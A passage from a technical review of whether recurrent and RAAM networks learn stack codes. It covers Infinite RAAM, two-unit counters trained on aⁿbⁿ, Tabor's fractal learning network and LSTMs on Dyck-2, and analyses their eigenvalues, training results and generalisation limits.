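The two V phrases differ only by the adjective, so adding their difference to the P phrase adds that adjective. When Voegtlin and Dominey set θ near zero, the network could store 34 structures, and all 19 new ones were combinations of this kind. Such sums can't be deeper than the trees they combine. The much larger counts in the table, and the greater depths, depend on a looser θ, which lets the network store a tree imperfectly and still recover the right words.

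Linearity also rules out a digit-shift code, even with exact arithmetic. Suppose a linear RAAM has to store every stack of m bits. Because each decoding step is linear, each bit is read as 0 or 1 depending on which side of a flat boundary the code lies. The m boundaries have to divide the space of codes into 2^m regions, one for each stack, which is impossible with fewer than m dimensions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three bits need eight. A linear RAAM therefore needs at least one unit for each level of a binary stack, like a shift register. It can store some deeper trees, but not all the possible contents at that depth.

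### Infinite RAAM

Levy, Melnik and Pollack (2000), in *Infinite RAAM*, trace the limits of the original design to its terminal test and describe three failures. Some codes never decode to terminals, so decoding runs forever. Some codes for unfinished trees look like terminals, so decoding stops too soon. Tightening the tolerances also produces more decoding errors.

Levy and colleagues derive their replacement by treating the reconstructor as an iterated function system. In their example, a code is a point (x, y) in the unit square. Four sigmoid units with 12 weights compute two new points from it, one for the left branch and one for the right. If both maps contract, applying them repeatedly brings every point ever closer to a fractal called the system's attractor. They define a point on the attractor as a terminal and stop decoding when they reach one. On a grid of finite resolution, every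 path reaches the attractor after a finite number of steps, so decoding always ends.

The attractor also determines the symbols. A point on it is labeled *a* if the left map sends another point on the attractor to it, and *b* if the right map does. A point that both maps reach belongs to both classes, and Levy and colleagues compare it to an ambiguous word such as "flying". All starting points that decode to the same tree form a region of the square.

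Several parts of this system involve no training. Levy and colleagues construct the encoder as the mathematical inverse of the decoder. They trace the regions for two subtrees backwards through the left and right maps and keep the points common to both. The terminal test and the labels follow from the attractor. For their main illustration, they had no target language and searched for weights that gave an appealing picture, a spiral they call the "Galaxy".

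They prove that, for any resolution of the attractor, they can construct weights with which the network generates exactly the trees of the language aⁿbⁿ. From any starting point, one of the two maps leads straight to the attractor and produces a symbol. The other leads to a point that needs further decoding, and the next symbol comes from the opposite side. Decoding thus takes an a from the front, then a b from the back, until both maps lead to the attractor. Strictly, the language also includes strings with one extra b, because the tree (a ((a b) b)) contains ((a b) b), which needs its own code. The length of the string depends on the number of steps to the attractor. Each length has only one tree, so the proof is about counting.

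Training was less successful. Levy and colleagues used hill climbing, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps those that help. They had earlier used it to find weights for aⁿbⁿ with the optional extra b, a search they call straightforward. But networks trained on the first 14 strings of aⁿbⁿ generated only six of them on average, and the best network generated ten. The average and the best were the same for the first 14 strings of the mirror language, which are at most six letters long, compared with up to 28 for the aⁿbⁿ strings.

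Of the output from the best network for aⁿbⁿ, 74% had the right form, compared with 14% for the best mirror-language network. Levy and colleagues explain that the left map tends to produce a's and the right map b's, which makes pairs such as (a a) difficult. They regard this as an advantage in a model of human language, where mirror-image constructions are rare. As evidence about stacks, however, the mirror-language result counts against the design, because only that language requires more than counting.

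Infinite RAAM also reverses the roles of contraction and expansion. Decoding contracts the distances between points, whereas a pop in a digit-shift code expands them, so two starting points that differ only in a deep symbol move even closer together before that symbol appears. The attractor must have enough fine detail to separate them. The depth still depends on precision, but in both the stored point and the terminal test.

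### Stack code or lookup table?

If a RAAM had learned a digit-shift code, pushing and popping would work the same way whatever the stack already held, so the network could store stacks it had not seen in training, up to the limit of its precision. More training should bring the pops closer to exact inverses of the pushes and increase the number of stacks the network can recover.

Voegtlin and Dominey observed the opposite. They trained standard RAAMs on Pollack's seven phrases for up to a million iterations and counted the trees that each could store. The average was highest after about 300 iterations. After that, the training error kept falling, but so did the number of trees, until only the 15 training structures were left. This is the best evidence that a fully trained RAAM of this size is a lookup table. It comes from one small set of phrases, and a larger and more varied set might have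 led the network to learn a more general rule. However, doubling the set to 14 phrases raised the best count only from 122 to 160.

A network that stops training early can store about a hundred trees it has never seen, so it is not purely a lookup table. Many of the new trees in Pollack's list reuse whole phrases from the training set, such as (P (D N)), in new positions. This is generalization, but it does not require the network to store deeper symbols at finer scales.

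The architecture also makes a digit-shift code unlikely. Suppose one unit holds a stack in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3. As its value q rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the value after a pop rises from 0 to 1. At q = 3/4 the top symbol is different, and the value after a pop is back at 0. In a single layer of sigmoid units, each output can only rise or only fall as q increases, so Pollack's reconstructor could not pop this stack with any weights. The restriction is looser with several units, but Pollack thought that a "real analog stack" would probably need a hidden layer in the reconstructor and true thresholds. Blair added both, but he fixed the codes in advance, so his networks could not learn their own.

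None of these experiments directly tested whether a trained RAAM stores deeper items at finer scales. The only stack code Pollack identified after training, the shift register, stores every level at the same scale.

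## Two-unit networks trained on aⁿbⁿ: counting by contraction and expansion

Pollack's associative memories had to store different items and return them in the right order. Counting is much easier, and in the 1990s researchers trained networks with only two hidden units to do it. The successful networks contract the state for each a and expand it for each b, as a digit-shift code does for pushes and pops. But most training runs failed, and some networks learned the solution and then lost it.

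### Pollack's hand-made bracket counter

*The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991) describes a single-unit recognizer for Dyck-1. The unit is the counter from the background section. It halves its value for every opening bracket, doubles it for every closing one, and accepts a string if the final value is above 0.75. For (()), the values are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

Pollack takes the doubling modulo 2, so a closing bracket that arrives when the value is 1 turns it into 0 instead of 2. Halving and doubling both leave 0 unchanged, so the recognizer rejects )( even though its brackets are equal in number. Pollack therefore doesn't need the second variable in which Moore recorded mistakes, but the method depends on exact arithmetic. If the value had returned to 0.99 instead of 1, the extra closing bracket would have made it 1.98, and the recognizer would have accepted the string.

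Pollack chose these maps by hand. In the same paper, he trained networks on small samples of regular languages, so the results did not show whether training could find a counter of this kind.

### Wiles and Elman's networks

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 simple recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings. The 356 training strings had values of n from 1 to 11, with a strong bias toward short ones: 129 of them were ab, and only seven had n = 11. The training method was backpropagation through time, which traces each error back through earlier steps of the sequence, in this case eight. Wiles and Elman tested the networks on every n up to 30 at three points in training:

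| Inputs seen in training | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 million | nine networks handled n up to 7, and one reached 11 |
| 2 million | four networks reached n = 12, and one reached 18 |
| 3 million | no network succeeded beyond n = 11 |

Most of the other networks predicted that the current symbol would repeat. Many of the networks that had generalized fell back to this rule by the third test. Further groups of 20 networks gave essentially the same results, and at least one of those networks reached about 18.

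Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one of them to act as a counter, with a value that rose or fell steadily with each a. During the a's, one unit oscillated in ever smaller steps. At the first b, it stopped oscillating, and the other unit began to oscillate in ever larger steps until its value crossed the threshold for predicting an a. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They extended the network's range to n = 85 by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand.

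During the a's, the network encodes the count as the distance of its internal state from a resting point, and this distance shrinks with every a. The state after seven a's has to differ from the state after eight, or the network could not produce the right number of b's. Their claim that nobody could read the exact count from the state during the a's therefore can't be strictly true.

### How a sigmoid unit can contract and expand

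In a simple recurrent network, a symbol can only add a constant to each unit's net input. Korsky and Berwick's construction works around this limit by switching between two units. The trained networks use both this switching and the curvature of the sigmoid.

As long as the input stays the same, we can add its effect to the bias b. A single unit with a connection to itself of weight w then follows the rule

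h → σ(wh + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Close to a fixed point h*, a value the rule leaves unchanged, each step multiplies the distance from h* by the slope of the map, w·h*(1 − h*). The unit's activation moves toward h* if the slope is between −1 and 1, and away from h* if the slope is outside this range. If the slope is negative, the activation lands on alternate sides of h*, which produces the oscillation.

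Changing the bias moves the fixed point to a steeper or flatter part of the sigmoid. With w = −5 and b = −0.386, for example, the fixed point is 0.2 and the slope there is −0.8. Raising b to 2.5 with the same w moves the fixed point to 0.5, where the slope is −1.25. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the second map expands distances as fast as the first contracts them.

One such unit is not enough to count. After many a's, its value would be close to 0.2, but distance is measured from 0.5 during the b's, so the small remainder that encodes the count would be negligible next to the gap of 0.3. The network therefore uses a second unit and has to transfer the remainder from one to the other.

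### Fixed points and saddles in two dimensions

With two hidden units, the state is a point in a square, and each symbol has a map that moves this point. Near a fixed point, such a map typically has two directions, called eigenvectors, along which it multiplies any displacement by a constant. This constant is the eigenvalue, and it plays the same role as the slope does for one unit. If both eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, the fixed point attracts from every side. If one is below 1 and the other above 1 in absolute value, the fixed point is a saddle point, which attracts along one direction and repels along the other.

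Wiles and colleagues give the values for one trained network:

| Map | Fixed point | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| for a | (0.44, 0.03) | −0.775 and −0.395 | attracting |
| for b | (0.05, 0.41) | −0.349 and −1.36 | saddle |

During the a's, the state approaches (0.44, 0.03). Once the faster contraction has died out, each a multiplies the state's distance from that point by 0.775. The first b sends the state across the square to near (0.05, 0.41). Each further b multiplies its distance from there by 1.36, until the state crosses the line where the output changes from b to a. Rodriguez and Wiles note that hand-coded counters also have matching rates, but that the saddle point, the oscillation and the division of the work between two units were unexpected.

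In 1999, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman analyzed two trained networks of this type and identified two conditions for counting beyond the training data. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, restate them as follows:

- The largest eigenvalues of the two maps, in absolute value, must be reciprocals of each other, so that each b undoes the contraction of one a.
- The fixed point for a must lie on the line through the saddle point along which the saddle attracts.

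The second condition preserves the count through the jump. A state exactly on this line moves straight toward the saddle. A state slightly off the line keeps its sideways displacement, which the b's then expand. If the fixed point for a is on the line, this displacement comes only from the count. Otherwise it also includes a constant error, which the b's expand too. At a contraction of 0.68 per step, ten a's reduce the original distance to about 2% and 18 a's to about 0.1%, so even a small constant error would eventually exceed the part of the displacement that comes from the count.

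Because the strings form a continuous stream, the network must also end each string in a state from which it can process the next. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman treat this as an informal third requirement.

### Bodén and Blair's second-order networks

Bodén and Blair tested these conditions on many more networks, using the second-order design that Pollack had trained in 1991. Such a network multiplies each component of the input by each component of the state, so each symbol has its own recurrent weights. The networks had two state units and trained on strings with n from 1 to 10, again mostly short ones.

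About 150 of 1,200 networks correctly predicted every string up to n = 10 at some point during training, which lasted at most 10,000 strings. The best training settings produced 40 such networks in 200 attempts. Bodén and Blair saved the weights whenever a network met this criterion, so these figures do not measure how many networks would have kept the solution.

The successful networks used three kinds of solution. About 80% oscillated like Wiles and Elman's, and about 15% used a spiral that nobody had seen before in simple recurrent networks. The rest were monotonic, meaning the state moved steadily in one direction during the a's and back during the b's. Monotonic solutions appeared only when training traced errors back no more than three steps, and they generalized poorly.

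| | Oscillating | Spiraling |
|---|---|---|
| Networks analyzed | 60 | 20 |
| Mean factor per a, near the fixed point | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Mean factor per b, near the fixed point | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Mean highest n after further training | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Highest n reached by any network | 29 | 19 |

In the oscillating networks, the leading eigenvalues averaged −0.68 for a and −1.42 for b. The absolute value of their product averaged 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The fixed point for a lay on the required line to within two decimal places. Both conditions therefore held, though the rates matched only approximately. Tabor's analysis of imperfect counters also led to the expectation that training would end near the exact solution but not on it.

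A simplified calculation shows how much this mismatch matters and why oscillation may help. If both maps are exactly linear near their fixed points, the displacement from the saddle after n a's and k b's is proportional to (−0.68)ⁿ(−1.42)ᵏ. This is positive when n + k is even, so the state after the last b is always on the positive side of the saddle and the state one b earlier is on the negative side. With the threshold on the positive side, the network only has to distinguish the final state from the one two b's earlier, whose displacement is smaller by a factor of 1.42², or about 2. A monotonic counter has to distinguish it from the state one b earlier, whose displacement is smaller by a factor of only 1.42. If the product of the two rates is 0.96, each additional level shrinks the final displacement by 4%, so a fixed threshold can work for about 17 levels with oscillation but only eight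 or nine without it.

The result for oscillation is close to the observed average of 18.9, but this may be a coincidence, because the real maps are curved and the product varied from network to network. Bodén and Blair also trained each successful network on up to 10,000 more strings and used its best performance during that training to calculate the average.

Rounding is unlikely to have set these limits. A contraction of 0.68 uses a little more than half a bit of precision for each *a*, so even float32 has room for about 40 levels.

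### Counting by spiraling

In the spiraling networks, each a turns the state around a fixed point and moves it inward, while each b turns it the other way around a nearby fixed point and moves it outward. The eigenvalues are complex, with the angle giving the rotation per step and the absolute value giving the contraction or expansion. They averaged 0.48 ± 0.83i for a and 0.61 ± 1.08i for b, or about a sixth of a turn per symbol.

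A spiral unwinds correctly only if the two fixed points are close together and the two rotations are equal. In the 20 networks that Bodén and Blair analyzed, the fixed points were 0.05 apart on average and the rotation angles differed by 0.03 radians, or less than two degrees.

The contraction and expansion rates near the fixed points are not reciprocal, however. Their means multiply to about 1.23, so a linear spiral would end up eight times too far out after ten levels. The networks still handled n = 10, so their contraction and expansion must balance farther from the fixed points, where the maps are curved and the eigenvalues no longer describe them. In some of these networks, the fixed point for a slightly repels the state, which then winds inward toward a small circle around the point. Thus, unlike the oscillating solution, some trained counters do not have reciprocal eigenvalues.

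Simple recurrent networks with two hidden units never learned the spiral solution. As Bodén and Blair explain, both symbols share the same recurrent weights, so the maps for the two symbols can't rotate in opposite directions. Changing the bias can alter the slope of each unit but not the signs of the connections between the units, and these signs determine the direction of rotation.

### From aⁿbⁿ to balanced brackets

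In aⁿbⁿ, the network only has to count up once and then down once. Bodén and Blair also used Dyck-1, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. In Dyck-1 the count can rise again after it has begun to fall, as in aabaaabbabbb. Each string had one outermost pair of brackets. The network could not predict every b, because another a might come at any time, so the criterion was whether it correctly predicted the a that starts the next string.

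This task requires the network to preserve the count when the input switches from a to b and from b to a. In oscillating networks, the saddle point for b must therefore also lie on the line through the fixed point for a along the eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue of the a map. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman had also identified this condition. Spiraling networks don't need to meet it, because their states at a given depth are nearly the same whichever symbol came last. For example, the states after aa and aaaabb nearly coincide.

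Bodén and Blair took 20 oscillating and 20 spiraling networks that had already learned aⁿbⁿ and trained them on up to 20,000 bracket strings. Most of these strings resembled aⁿbⁿ, while the test strings changed direction more often. With the best settings, six of the oscillating networks and five of the spiraling ones were correct on all 20 test strings. On 100 further strings, ten oscillating networks scored 78 on average, with a best score of 100, and ten spiraling ones scored 52 on average, with a best score of 91. Every network kept the type of solution it had started with.

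They had expected spirals to suit brackets better but acknowledge that the results contradict this. The spirals had also generalized less well on aⁿbⁿ, so they may have been less accurate counters from the start.

They also trained 300 networks on bracket strings, starting from small random weights, and none succeeded. More complicated training strings made the results worse. The successes depended on learning aⁿbⁿ first and then training on bracket strings that were mostly similar to aⁿbⁿ.

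### Why training misses or loses the solution

In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on strings up to n = 10 and counted a network as successful if it handled every string up to n = 12. The success rate was 60% with the best settings and around 20% on average. It was lower when training traced errors back five or fewer steps.

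The about 200 successful sets of weights that were saved fell into eight main groups. These groups were mirror images of one another, produced by swapping the two hidden units or reversing the direction in which they vary. Apart from these differences, all the networks that generalized used essentially the same oscillating solution.

This solution is fragile because it needs slopes close to −1. If a unit contracts quickly, the differences between long runs of a's soon become too small to use, so a network that counts to high numbers must contract and expand slowly. The slope must therefore be slightly below 1 in magnitude for a and slightly above 1 for b. At exactly −1 there is a bifurcation, where a tiny change in a weight can switch the unit from settling at its fixed point to alternating between two values.

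Pollack had already seen training cross such a boundary in 1991, in a network learning to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Up to epoch 84 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), long strings of 1s all led to the same output. At epoch 85 the output began to alternate between two values, and further training made the difference between them larger. That network could safely move away from the boundary after crossing it, but a network for aⁿbⁿ has to keep one unit just short of the boundary and the other just beyond it.

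Bodén and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that they at first moved smoothly toward the solution region. Near the region's boundary, the error gradients, which determine the size and direction of each weight change, became very steep and irregular, and the weights began to fluctuate. Eventually one large change pushed the network out of the region. The gradients were even more irregular for longer strings, so adding such strings to the training set would not easily fix the problem. In one test network, changing three related weights together made learning much more stable.

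Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, tried to make the search easier by fixing some weights at values found in a successful network. The benefit varied widely, even between similar sets of fixed weights. Hill climbing worked more reliably. Wiles and colleagues report that it learned the task stably and reached n = 49, at one point jumping there from n = 42 without having seen strings of that length. Two sigmoid units can therefore count much further than the gradient-trained networks did.

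A unit without upper or lower limits can count by adding and subtracting, which avoids the need for reciprocal slopes, but recurrent networks that can count exactly still generally do not learn to do so. This problem led El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, to derive conditions under which a single linear unit counts exactly.

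### Stack mechanism, counter code

Bodén and Blair describe both of their solutions as new implementations of a stack and compare them with Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 code. If a stack holds only 0s, its values in that code are 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on, approaching 1/3, and each push divides the remaining distance by four. The oscillating networks also approach a fixed point with each push, though at a rate of about 0.7 instead of 1/4, and move away from another one with each pop. Training thus produced the matched contraction and expansion of a digit-shift code without anyone building it in.

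But a base-4 stack that holds only 0s is a counter. All of these networks were trained with a single stack symbol, so they needed to learn only one kind of push, and their hidden states are counter codes. Their success is not evidence that a network can store different symbols and retrieve them in the right order.

The learned rates would not carry over directly to a second symbol. If pushing either symbol shrinks an interval to 0.68 of its length, the two results must overlap, because together they would need 1.36 times the space available. A threshold on this one axis could then not identify the top symbol. To separate the symbols, the network would have to contract by more than half with each push or use another dimension.

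For a clearer test of stack-like memory, Wiles and Elman proposed palindromes, such as the strings of the mirror language.

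## Networks trained on languages that need a stack of several symbols

*Learning Exponential State-Growth Languages by Hill Climbing* (Tabor, 2003) classes palindromes as an exponential state-growth language, meaning that the number of situations a network must distinguish grows exponentially with sentence length. By 2003, recurrent networks had done much worse on such languages than on those with linear growth, such as aⁿbⁿ.

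Some languages that appear to need a stack can be recognized by counting. In aⁿbᵐBᵐAⁿ, the second half mirrors the first, but the a's always come before the b's, so two counts are enough. After ten opening letters, a machine has to distinguish at most 11 situations, compared with 1,024 in the mirror language. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) notes that LSTMs had learned aⁿbᵐBᵐAⁿ and generalized far beyond their training strings, while earlier attempts to learn languages with more than one type of bracket had performed poorly.

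### Early attempts with simple recurrent networks

Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, trained a network on a simple palindrome language. The network learned to count in a way that depended on the symbol, and to copy and store a count. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, extended this to more tasks and described the trained networks as sets of interdependent counters. One network had something like an explicit store for its count, while others held the information in slight displacements of their trajectories.

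These networks did poorly when the letters were mixed. According to Tabor, Rodríguez reported 39 correct results on 114 palindrome sequences that contained both a's and b's. These were probably all the sequences of two to six letters that contain both, since there are exactly 114. If so, 30 of them consist of a run of one letter followed by a run of the other, and a network could process those by keeping two counts. A score of 39 is therefore weak evidence that the network stored the order of the letters in general.

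*Dynamic representations of stack- and queue-like syntactic structures* (Grüning, 2005) compared nested dependencies, as in abBA, with crossed ones, as in abAB, which need a queue instead of a stack. Simple recurrent networks found solutions for both languages but had more difficulty learning the crossed one. Grüning attributes this difference to the simple dynamical systems that the solutions resemble.

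A digit-shift code also suits a stack better than a queue. Pushing and popping both act on the leading digit, whereas a queue adds symbols at one end and removes them at the other. If new symbols go in front, the next one to leave is the last digit, at the finest scale. If they go behind, the amount to add depends on how many symbols are already stored, so the network also has to track the scale. People, however, seem to find the queue's order easier. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, found that adults learned a crossed grammar more easily than a matching nested one.

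### Tabor's fractal learning neural network

Tabor designed a network specifically for learning a fractal code and named it the fractal learning neural network (FLNN). It has four layers. The first has one unit for each word, and the second has two linear units that hold the state z. Each word s applies its own map to this state:

z → a_s · z + b_s

The factor a_s is a single number that multiplies both units, and the offset b_s is a pair of numbers. One word can therefore contract the state exactly and another can expand it exactly, without the curved sigmoid that the networks for aⁿbⁿ relied on. The third layer has three Gaussian units that detect which branch of the fractal the state is on. Each unit responds strongly when z lies in a disk around the unit's center. The fourth layer turns the activity of these units into a probability for each next word.

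Tabor (2009), in *Dynamical Insight into Structure in Connectionist Models*, describes in detail one training language, a shorter version of the abcd language he had encoded on the Sierpinski triangle. Its basic phrase is abc, and another complete phrase follows each letter with a probability of 0.2. The stack needs only two symbols, because an a pushes A, a b changes A to B, and a c pops B.

Tabor fixed much of the solution in advance. He used the fewest state units and Gaussian units that he knew to be sufficient, removed the connections between the two state units, and set the width of the disks. The state returned to (0, 0) at the start of every sentence. During training, the network received the exact probabilities of the next words instead of single examples. It had to learn the factors, the offsets, the centers of the disks and the output weights.

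Tabor trained the networks by hill climbing. At each step, he tried raising and lowering each weight by 0.001, one weight at a time, and ran the whole training set after each trial. He kept the single change that reduced the error most. A typical network took 51,174 steps. The small, fixed step size may have helped, because sudden large weight changes often destroyed the solution in the gradient-trained networks for aⁿbⁿ. But the method is slow, and Tabor does not consider it biologically plausible.

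He trained 15 networks on each of two languages with exponential state growth:

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Longest training sentence | 9 words | 6 words |
| Test sentences | 12 to 15 words | 8 to 10 words |
| Networks that learned the training set perfectly | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Tabor counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the true probabilities than to those of any other situation in the language. The successful networks made few errors on the test sentences, which had up to five levels of nesting. In Tabor's 2009 chapter, nine networks trained on the abc language, evidently the nine successes in the first column, averaged 99.4% correct over 4,755 words.

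That figure makes the task look harder than it was, because the network needs its stack only after a c, and only every third word is a c. After an a or a b, the probabilities of the next word depend only on that letter. An error rate of 0.6% means about 27 errors per network. If all of them came after a c, the error rate there was 1.7%.

Most of the test sentences were also longer than the training sentences but no more deeply nested. The grammar produces 328 sentences of 12 or 15 words, and 228 of them never have more than three symbols on the stack, the maximum in training. In each of the other 100, at least one prediction depends on a symbol that has been more than three levels down. A memory that held only the top three symbols and guessed the rest would make at least 50 errors on average and still score almost 99%. The networks averaged about half as many errors, so they retained some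 information about symbols below the training depth.

### From a count to a fractal

Tabor plotted the states that a network visited at five stages of training:

| Training steps | States visited while the stack grows |
|---|---|
| 0 | a single point |
| 550 | points along a line |
| 1,000 | an unbounded lattice |
| 10,000 | a bounded fractal with overlapping branches |
| 51,174 | a fractal with separate branches |

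The lattice is a counter code. At that stage all the factors are still close to 1, so each word only adds its offset to the state, and the sum depends on how many a's and b's the network has read, not on their order. Once the factors for pushing fall below 1, older symbols contribute less to the state than recent ones, so the order starts to matter. At first the branches overlap at a fairly coarse scale, which limits the stack depth the network can handle. Further training moves the first overlap to finer scales until the branches separate completely.

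To work as an exact stack, the network must return to its starting point after every complete phrase. The three factors a_a, a_b and a_c must therefore multiply to exactly 1, and the offsets must cancel. The trained network met these conditions only approximately. Its states after a pop lie slightly to one side of the corresponding states after a push, and Tabor identifies this mismatch as the source of the errors on the test sentences. The trained counters for aⁿbⁿ had the same imperfection.

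Of the experiments on learned stacks so far, this one comes closest to producing a digit-shift code with several symbols. But the architecture left few alternatives. Two linear units with one common factor per word have no separate slots for the levels of a stack, so they can store a deep stack only by scaling. As with Pollack's recognizers, the fractal shape is weak evidence by itself. More importantly, hill climbing separated the branches and found an expansion that almost undoes the contraction.

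Tabor asks how much the constraints predetermined this result. He says that closely related networks can process every context-free language and can also behave in many other ways, but he does not know how many of these behaviors training can reach. He also leaves open whether the network would generalize as well with more hidden units than it needs. As evidence for a general solution, he reports that networks trained on other small subsets of the abc language converged on the same behavior.

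### Simple recurrent networks on a mirror language

Tabor, Cho and Szkudlarek (2012), in *Fractal Unfolding*, looked for the same code in networks that were not designed to use it. They trained 71 simple recurrent networks, each with ten sigmoid hidden units, on a mirror language with an end marker. 2 closes 1, 3 closes 4, and 5 ends the sentence, as in 1 4 3 2 5. The language has two sentences with one level of nesting, four with two levels, and eight with three.

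Each network saw 5,600 sentences in 14 blocks. The first blocks contained only one level of nesting, later ones added a second level, and the last three added a third. This order copied the one used in an experiment in which 71 students watched boxes change color on a screen and tried to predict which would change next. Tabor and colleagues added a different amount of random noise to each network's weights to reproduce the spread of the students' scores.

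No network generalized to three levels on the first attempt, but two of the students did, correctly predicting the first example of each of the four three-level sentence types they saw. Several networks learned the third level once their training included it. The best four made 1, 3, 3 and 3 errors on the 56 transitions in the eight sentences. Only 24 of these transitions, the last two closing symbols and the end marker in each sentence, require the network to remember anything before the latest opening symbol.

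For comparison, Tabor and colleagues built an ideal automaton by hand. Its state has two coordinates. The first holds the stack as binary digits: a 1 changes h₁ to h₁/2 + 1, and a 4 changes it to h₁/2. The second halves at every push, so it records the depth. The first closing symbol also reverses the sign of both coordinates to mark the start of the second half of the sentence. For sentences of up to three levels, the automaton has 22 different states.

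They then took two measurements of the hidden states:

- **Separability.** They grouped the hidden states by the automaton state to which they correspond and checked whether a flat boundary could separate each group from every other. On average this was true of 17.6 of the 22 groups, and in six networks it was true of all of them.
- **Neighbors.** For each of the 20 groups with something on the stack, they found the nearest group with one symbol fewer. They checked whether the ideal automaton has the same neighbor. On average, 3.5 of the 20 neighbors were unexpected, and the best networks, trained without noise, had only one.

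If the neighbors were random, about 15 of the 20 would be unexpected, so the hidden states clearly have some of the predicted structure. Tabor and colleagues conclude that the networks approximate a fractal grammar. But much of the same structure could come from a suffix code, which records the most recent inputs at successively finer scales, whether or not a stack would still hold them. A suffix code and a stack code contain the same information until the first pop, because up to then the sentence has only opening symbols.

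Of the 22 groups, 14 occur directly after a push, so a suffix code would separate them too. A network that separated all 14 and fewer than half of the other eight would still reach 17.6. A suffix code would also give the expected neighbor in 12 of the 20 cases. If the other eight neighbors were random, five would be unexpected on average, not much worse than the 3.5 observed. The best networks did clearly better, but the averages for all 71 do not show how well the networks organize their states after a pop.

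*Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* shows that when a finite-state source generates the input, the activations of recurrent networks with small initial weights form fractal clusters even before training. Tabor and colleagues do not report the same two measurements for untrained networks, which would be a useful baseline.

The 2012 study also can't distinguish an unbounded code from a memory for three levels. Tabor and colleagues analyzed hidden states only from sentences of the depths used in training, and distinguishing 22 situations takes fewer than five bits. Hewitt and colleagues construct a simple recurrent network that keeps two copies of the stack, one shifted down for a push and one shifted up for a pop. The input symbol switches off the unneeded copy. For two bracket types and three levels, the network uses 12 units and stores every level at the same scale.

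Tabor and colleagues also expected a continuous path from shallow to deep nesting, as in the FLNN, so a network that had mastered two levels would need less change to master a third. As evidence, they reported that accuracy late in the first 11 blocks correlated with accuracy on three-level sentences, at 0.98 for all such sentences and 0.53 for the first examples. However, each network had its own level of noise throughout the experiment, and a noisier network would probably do worse at every depth, which would produce the correlations even without such a path.

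*Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013), from the same group, again compares an FLNN with a simple recurrent network, using center-embedded sequences that include mirror languages. It describes a new training scheme that seems to make learning easier, and argues that both kinds of network change continuously in a way that symbolic grammars cannot. The FLNN results and both comparisons come from one laboratory, so they do not independently replicate one another.

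More recent experiments on these languages do not always require deep stacks. *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025) compares network designs, some of them recurrent, on grammars that include context-free ones, but all its strings have 12 letters. Matched pairs can nest at most six deep in such strings, so a network with finite memory could get a perfect score.

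### Recovering from a mistake

The FLNN starts every sentence from the same state, but a simple recurrent network reads a continuous stream and carries any error into the next sentence. *Fractal grammars which recover from perturbations* (Tabor, 2015) shows that the earlier hand-built codes never recover from such an error. In Moore's two-symbol code with α = 1/7 and a starting value of 1, pushing the first symbol and wrongly popping the second leaves the state at −2. Correctly pushing and popping the first symbol after that moves the state to 1/7 and back to −2, however many times it is repeated. A pop undoes a push everywhere in the space, so a matched push and pop returns a displaced state to the same wrong position.

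A pop only has to undo a push at the points that grammatical sentences reach. Elsewhere, the map can lead the state back to them. For aⁿbⁿ, Tabor uses these maps, starting from 0:

a: x → x/2 + 1

b: x → 2x + 2 if x < −1; 0 if −1 ≤ x < 1; −2x + 2 if x ≥ 1

The string aabb takes the state through 1, 1.5, −1 and 0. Suppose a disturbance moves it from 1 to 1.15 after the first a. The rest of the string then takes it through 1.575 and −1.15 to −0.3 instead of 0. The next aabb takes it through 0.85, 1.425 and −0.85 to exactly 0, because the flat middle of the map for b erases the remaining error. Tabor proves that this system recovers from any disturbance within two sentences. He extends the method to mirror languages with any number of symbol pairs, using one more dimension than there are pairs.

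Tabor chose these maps by hand, so they show that a fractal stack code can correct its errors between sentences, but not that training produces such a code. Within a sentence, each pop still enlarges any error in the stored symbols.

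## Gated networks: what LSTMs and GRUs learn instead

By the late 2010s, most work on recurrent networks used gated designs instead of the simple recurrent networks of the earlier experiments. A gate is a unit that multiplies another value by a number between 0 and 1, which controls how much of that value passes through. In LSTMs and GRUs, the two most common gated designs, the current symbol and the previous state determine the gates' values, which set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add.

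### LSTMs on brackets of two types

An LSTM can count by adding and subtracting, but Dyck-2 also requires remembering the order of the brackets. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, gave an LSTM the beginning of a Dyck-2 string and trained it to predict which of the two closing brackets came next. They generated a million strings of 100 characters and used half of them for training. With 50 hidden units, the LSTM was wrong in 0.38% of the test cases, and about 20 units were enough for an error rate of 1%.

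They then left some depths out of the training set. On average, ten-unit LSTMs trained only on odd depths made 5.9 times as many errors on even depths. LSTMs trained only on depths below 13 did much worse on deeper cases or failed completely. Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that the LSTM had not learned the rules of the language, because a network with the right rules would generalize.

Finite precision could explain the failures on deeper strings, since even an exact stack code runs out of digits, but not the errors on even depths, which lie between odd depths that the network handled better. However, a ratio of error rates can make a modest problem look severe. A sixfold increase from 2% to 12%, for example, would still leave the network right in most cases.

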